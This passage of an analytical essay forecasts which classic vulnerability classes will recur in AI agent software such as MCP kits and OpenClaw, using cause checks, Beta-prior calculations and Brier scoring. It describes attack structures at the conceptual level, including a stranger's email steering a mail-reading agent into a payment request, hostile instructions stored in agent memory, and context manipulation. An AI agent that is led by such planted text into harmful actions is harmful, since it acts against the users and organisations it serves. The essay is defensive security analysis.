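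The mapping is incomplete as a forecast of which old classes will return, because it omits race conditions, which have occurred in several agent products. They are missing because Singh and colleagues started from ten known risks and looked for the closest old flaw to each, which excluded any old flaw that resembled none of the ten. They then organised their literature search around the same pairs, which made the 105 studies they selected less likely to reveal a missing pair.

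Matching agent risks to old flaws is also likely to succeed, because almost any risk has some closest old flaw. Only misinformation received no CWE label. A forecaster has to start from the old classes, including those that might not return, and check whether the cause of each is present in agent systems.

### The procedure

The following procedure relies mainly on checking causes, and uses past counts and reference classes to attach numbers.

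1. Name the class and say whether the forecast concerns its literal or its structural form.
2. List the causes, meaning the conditions without which the flaw cannot exist.
3. Check whether agents meet each condition.
4. Check whether a programming language, a shared software kit or a default setting already blocks the flaw.
5. Ask whether people have tools to find the flaw and a label under which to record it.
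6. Write a question with a date, a threshold and a public source that will settle it.

Checking defaults limits the list by ruling out classes such as PHP remote file inclusion on most platforms. Naming the form matters because vulnerability records are much more useful for answering questions about ordinary code than about the model.

The table applies the first five steps to eight classes. The CWE numbers are examples of the labels that records might carry.

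| Class and form | Cause | Do agents have it? | What already blocks it? | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection (literal) | A tool passes outside text to a program that interprets it | Yes, in many tools | Nothing by default; developers must separate or check arguments | CWE-77, 78, 88 |
| Request forgery between agents (structural) | An agent uses its own authority for a request without knowing who prompted it | Yes, where agents delegate work | Little; website checks don't identify the text behind a request | CWE-352 or 918, but none specific to agents |
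| Races (literal) | Something changes between a check and an action | Yes | Exact binding of approvals, in some products | CWE-362, 367 |
| Instructions stored in memory (structural) | An agent saves outside text and later reads it without its origin | Yes, where agents keep notes | Nothing reliable | CWE-1427, shared with all prompt injection |
| Session and replay faults (literal) | A server doesn't tie a message or task to one client and one use | Yes | Checks on each request, if developers add them | Several, including CWE-294 and 384 |
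| Name confusion (literal) | Several parties can claim the same short name | Yes | Full names and lock files, where used | CWE-426 and others |
| Resource exhaustion (literal) | One request can cause unlimited work | Yes | Safer pattern matching in Go and Rust; limits elsewhere | CWE-400, 834, 1333 |
| Memory errors (literal) | The language doesn't check memory access | Mainly in inference engines and browsers | Python and TypeScript, for ordinary agent code | CWE-787 and others |

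Request forgery shows why the form has to be explicit. In March 2026, OSV's *GHSA-89xv-2j6f-qhc8* (2026) described a flaw in MCP's Go kit, which accepted requests that a hostile web page had sent through a visitor's browser. The kit did not check the Origin header, which names the website behind a request. This is the literal web flaw, and checking the header helps stop it.

The cause takes another form between agents. Suppose an agent that reads a company's incoming mail can request payments through a second agent. A stranger's email misleads the first agent into sending the second a properly authenticated request. An Origin check would not stop the request, because it really does come from the first agent. The second agent would need information showing that the stranger's text had prompted the request.

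For instructions stored in memory, Zhang and colleagues say the code that writes to memory needs its own check. Recording each note's source would help, but only if later summaries included it.

Session faults have already appeared in the official MCP kits. GitLab's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026) reports that an experimental feature of the Python kit did not check which session had created a task, so on a server with several clients, any client could read or cancel the others' tasks. In a replay, an attacker instead reuses something that was once valid. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes a related threat among its 23 kinds of attack, in which a server reverts to an older version of a tool with known flaws, avoiding the checks made on the newer one.

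### Occurring and appearing in the records

A flaw can occur without producing a CVE record. Snyk's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition Affecting openclaw package, versions &lt;2026.3.11* (2026) describes an OpenClaw race that had a public advisory and the correct label, but no CVE number. Researchers could find it by searching GitHub's or Snyk's advisories, but not by searching CVE records.

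Losses at each stage multiply. As an illustration, suppose that instructions stored in memory cause 4% of all flaws in a set of products. If people find them half as often as other flaws, half of those found receive a CVE number, and half of those get an identifiable description, the visible share is about:

4% × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%

The next table therefore gives two probabilities for each class. "Occurs" means that someone publishes a new, reproducible case in 2027 in agent software that people use, or in a component it runs on. "Recorded" means that the class makes up more than 2% of the MCP-related CVE records published that year, judged by label and, for the structural forms, by description. The probabilities illustrate the method. They come from the reasoning shown and from judgement, and no track record supports them.

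| Class | Occurs | Recorded | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 99% | 97% | 29% and 51% of reported flaws in two MCP datasets; no general default blocks it |
| Request forgery between agents | 80% | 3% | The cause is present, but only one of 470 OpenClaw advisories concerned communication between agents |
| Races | 99% | 25% | Several cases in 2026, but few in MCP records; calculated below |
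| Instructions stored in memory | 97% | 5% | No sound defence, but weak reporting and a shared label |
| Session and replay faults | 98% | 50% | Flaws in official kits in 2026, but records scattered over many labels |
| Name confusion | 95% | 10% | Known cases in coding agents, but none among the 24 MCP records |
| Resource exhaustion | 99% | 75% | About 4% of both the 24 MCP records and the 446 OpenClaw advisories |
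| Memory errors | 97% | 3% | Likely beneath agents, but rare in code whose description mentions MCP |

Nearly every number in the "occurs" column is close to 100%, because most of these flaws were still turning up in 2026 and nothing has removed their causes. That makes the column a poor test of forecasting skill. The forecasts in the "recorded" column could more easily prove wrong, but for the structural classes they measure reporting habits as much as danger. For someone deciding whether to protect an agent's memory, the 97% chance that the flaw occurs matters far more than the 5% chance that it is recorded.

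### Will races exceed 2% of MCP-related records?

A forecaster could ask, "Of the MCP-related CVE records published in 2027, will more than 2% carry CWE-362, CWE-367 or a more specific race label?" They could resolve the question using the official CVE list on 1 July 2028, leaving six months for late corrections. They also have to set some counting rules in advance, because a question that sounds precise can still leave room for argument.

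- A record counts as MCP-related if it meets He and colleagues' conditions, so its description must mention MCP in connection with AI and concern a specific MCP component.
- Each CVE number counts once. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) is a second advisory for a race in the official TypeScript kit, issued because another package depended on that kit.
- A record with several labels counts if any of them is a race label. NVD's *CVE-2026-44694* (2026), for example, lists both a check-to-use race and server-side request forgery.
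- The question is void if there are fewer than 50 records, because a single race would then exceed 2%.

Deciding which records concern MCP still takes some judgment. Two researchers reviewed 30 of the records that He and colleagues had excluded, and they agreed on 29. If the result is close to a 2% threshold, one disputed record could decide the answer.

The calculation starts with a prior, which is what the forecaster believes before counting. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to express uncertainty about a share. Beta(1, 99) has an average of 1% and carries about as much weight as 100 earlier records. The 1% reflects a judgement that races are uncommon in the records because they are hard to find and often get other labels.

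To update the distribution, the forecaster adds the number of races to its first figure and the number of other records to its second. He and colleagues' 24 records contain no race, so Beta(1, 99) becomes Beta(1, 123). When the first figure is 1, the chance that the true share exceeds a value x is (1 − x) raised to the power of the second figure:

P(share > 2%) = 0.98¹²³ ≈ 0.083

The illustrative forecast is therefore about 8%. The prior alone would have given 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14%, so the answer comes mostly from the assumption rather than the data.

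The data also need correcting because they omit a race. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists a flaw in MCP's official TypeScript kit under CWE-362, a general label for races. It appeared on 4 February 2026, within He and colleagues' search period, but is not among their 24 records. Adding only this record would bias the estimate toward races, since a search for missing races would overlook other missing records. The records for mcp-remote and the MCP Inspector are also missing, and neither describes a race. Adding all three gives one race in 27 records.

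The distribution is now Beta(2, 125). With a first figure of 2, the chance of exceeding 2% is the chance of drawing no more than one race in 126 records when the share is exactly 2%:

P(share > 2%) = 0.98¹²⁶ + 126 × 0.02 × 0.98¹²⁵ ≈ 0.28

One overlooked record raises the forecast from 8% to 28%, though it is debatable whether the flaw is a race. GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) describes how, when several clients shared one connection object, their messages could have the same identification number, and the server could then send a reply to the wrong client. No check went out of date, so the flaw could equally count as a session fault. But the forecast question is about labels, and this record counts under its rules.

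The next table shows how other assumptions change both versions. Beta(1, 44) has an average of 2.2%, the same as in the OpenClaw advisories, and carries the weight of 45 records. Beta(1, 1) treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

| Assumption | No race in 24 | One race in 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 8% | 28% |
| Beta(1, 44) | 25% | 58% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 60% | 89% |
| Beta(1, 99), new tools favour races | 46% | 81% |
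| Beta(1, 99), new tools favour other flaws | 1% | 4% |

Beta(1, 1) is a poor choice here despite looking neutral, because it assigns equal probability to shares above and below 50%. The OpenClaw prior is more reasonable, but the advisories behind it come from one product with an unusually elaborate approval system, and most of them would not count as MCP-related.

The last two rows are based on Zhang and colleagues' tests of Semgrep and CodeQL, two widely used tools that search source code. They gave both tools extra rules written for agents and checked how many of the 446 OpenClaw flaws each could find. The new rules raised the number of races found, out of ten, from one to nine for Semgrep and from three to nine for CodeQL.

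Better tools raise the share of races among detected flaws only if they improve detection of races more than detection of other flaws. With Semgrep, race detection rose ninefold and overall detection rose 2.8-fold, from 23.5% to 66.1%, a ratio of about 3.2. With CodeQL, race detection tripled and overall detection rose 5.9-fold, from 13.0% to 77.1%, a ratio of about 0.5. Multiplying the odds of a race by these ratios gives the two rows.

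Ten races are too few to estimate the factors precisely. The test was also generous, because it counted a flaw as found if the tool flagged anything in a file the repair had changed. When Zhang and colleagues ran the rules on the current OpenClaw code and checked 50 warnings by hand, only six were real. Developers may not want to sort through so many false alarms, although a language model could do some of the sorting.

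Large searches by a single company could change the records too. *Hunt Them All* describes how the security company Trend Micro used Google's Gemini models to look for flaws in about 19,000 MCP servers. If a search of that size produced several hundred CVE records in 2027, the share of race conditions would depend heavily on which flaws one system can easily recognise.

The forecast needs one more adjustment because the question concerns the share observed in a single year, which can differ from the underlying share by chance. If 2027 brings 200 MCP-related records, at least five would have to be races. Allowing for chance variation changes the original estimate from 8.3% to 8.9% and the corrected one from 28% to 25%. The earlier table gives 25% because it uses the corrected count with the original prior. The OpenClaw evidence is a reason to raise that forecast, though the label on the one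 known race is doubtful, which favors lowering it.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome.

| Forecast | Score if races exceed 2% | Score if they do not |
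|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| 25% | 0.563 | 0.063 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The 8% forecast scores very well if races stay at or below 2% and very badly if they exceed it. The 25% forecast scores slightly worse in the first case, which is more likely, but much better in the second. It has the better expected score if the real chance of races exceeding 2% is above 16.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

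A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster reasoned better, since events with a probability of 8% happen about one time in twelve. Scoring all eight "recorded" forecasts together would be more informative. If the probabilities in that column were exactly right, their expected average score would be about 0.11, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything.

A tougher test is to compare the table with a simple rule, such as assigning 95% to every class that appears among the 24 MCP records and 5% to the rest. The rule would give nearly the same forecasts as the table for command injection, memory errors and both structural classes. Checking causes can improve on the rule mainly for races, session faults and resource exhaustion, where the two sets of forecasts differ most. If it does no better there, the simple rule is preferable because it takes less work.

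### Objections to reasoning from history

One objection is that people choose analogies after they know the answer. People who compare prompt injection with SQL injection already know that prompt injection is serious. Green and Armstrong suspect that forecasters who work without a structure stop searching once they find an analogy that supports their view. They cite US officials who relied on the example of Milford Haven, a port in Wales, when approving an oil refinery in Maine. Two critics objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

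The best reply is to commit to the analogies and causes before the outcomes are known, and to include classes that faded. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they wrote search rules using 229 advisories published before April 2026, then ran them once on 217 later ones. With the new rules, Semgrep found 65.5% of the earlier flaws and 66.8% of the later ones, and CodeQL found 79.0% and 75.1%. In this project at least, patterns from old flaws still helped to recognise new ones. The test covers only a few months of one product, though, and recognising a flaw in code is easier than predicting it before anyone writes the code.

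The objection still partly applies to the eight classes here. Known cases in agents influenced the choice of most of them, so a good score in 2027 would partly reflect that knowledge. A cleaner test would start from an old list, such as the 2006 counts, and forecast whether each class on it, including format strings and MS-DOS device names, will reappear in agents.

Another objection is that broad classes are bound to recur, because with enough software and enough people looking, somebody will find an example of almost anything. The 446 OpenClaw advisories alone carried 84 different CWE labels. The objection is correct for a forecast that a class "will occur", as the column of probabilities near 100% shows.

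Narrower forecasts are easier to test than "request forgery will recur", which no plausible result could count against. They can name a share, a component or a date, or predict an absence. For instance, the weakness to hostile web pages that the TypeScript, Python and Go kits for MCP shared should also turn up in kits for other languages. A forecaster could list the official kits that have had no such advisory and check at the end of 2027 how many had since received one. A count of zero would be evidence against the reasoning behind the forecast.

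The hardest objection to answer is that vulnerabilities in agents may have causes with no precedent. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one stage of attacks on agents, which they call context manipulation, has no equivalent in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The attacker changes what the model takes to be true or relevant, and the agent then makes harmful calls without the attacker running any code. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, regard prompt injection as a modern form of classical injection.

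The two descriptions are partly compatible. Outside text could influence actions on earlier platforms too. It is much harder to find a precedent there for text that does this through the meaning of ordinary sentences, including plausible statements that contain no command. The false account number in an invoice has a precedent in fraud against people, but a forecaster who looked only at software vulnerability records would not find it.

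No method based on old vulnerability classes can list the new ones. A forecaster can at best reserve some probability for them and write a question whose answer would reveal them. One such question is whether MITRE will add a fifth AI-specific weakness by the end of 2027. That is easy to check, but someone would still have to judge whether the new entry describes a new cause or renames an old one.
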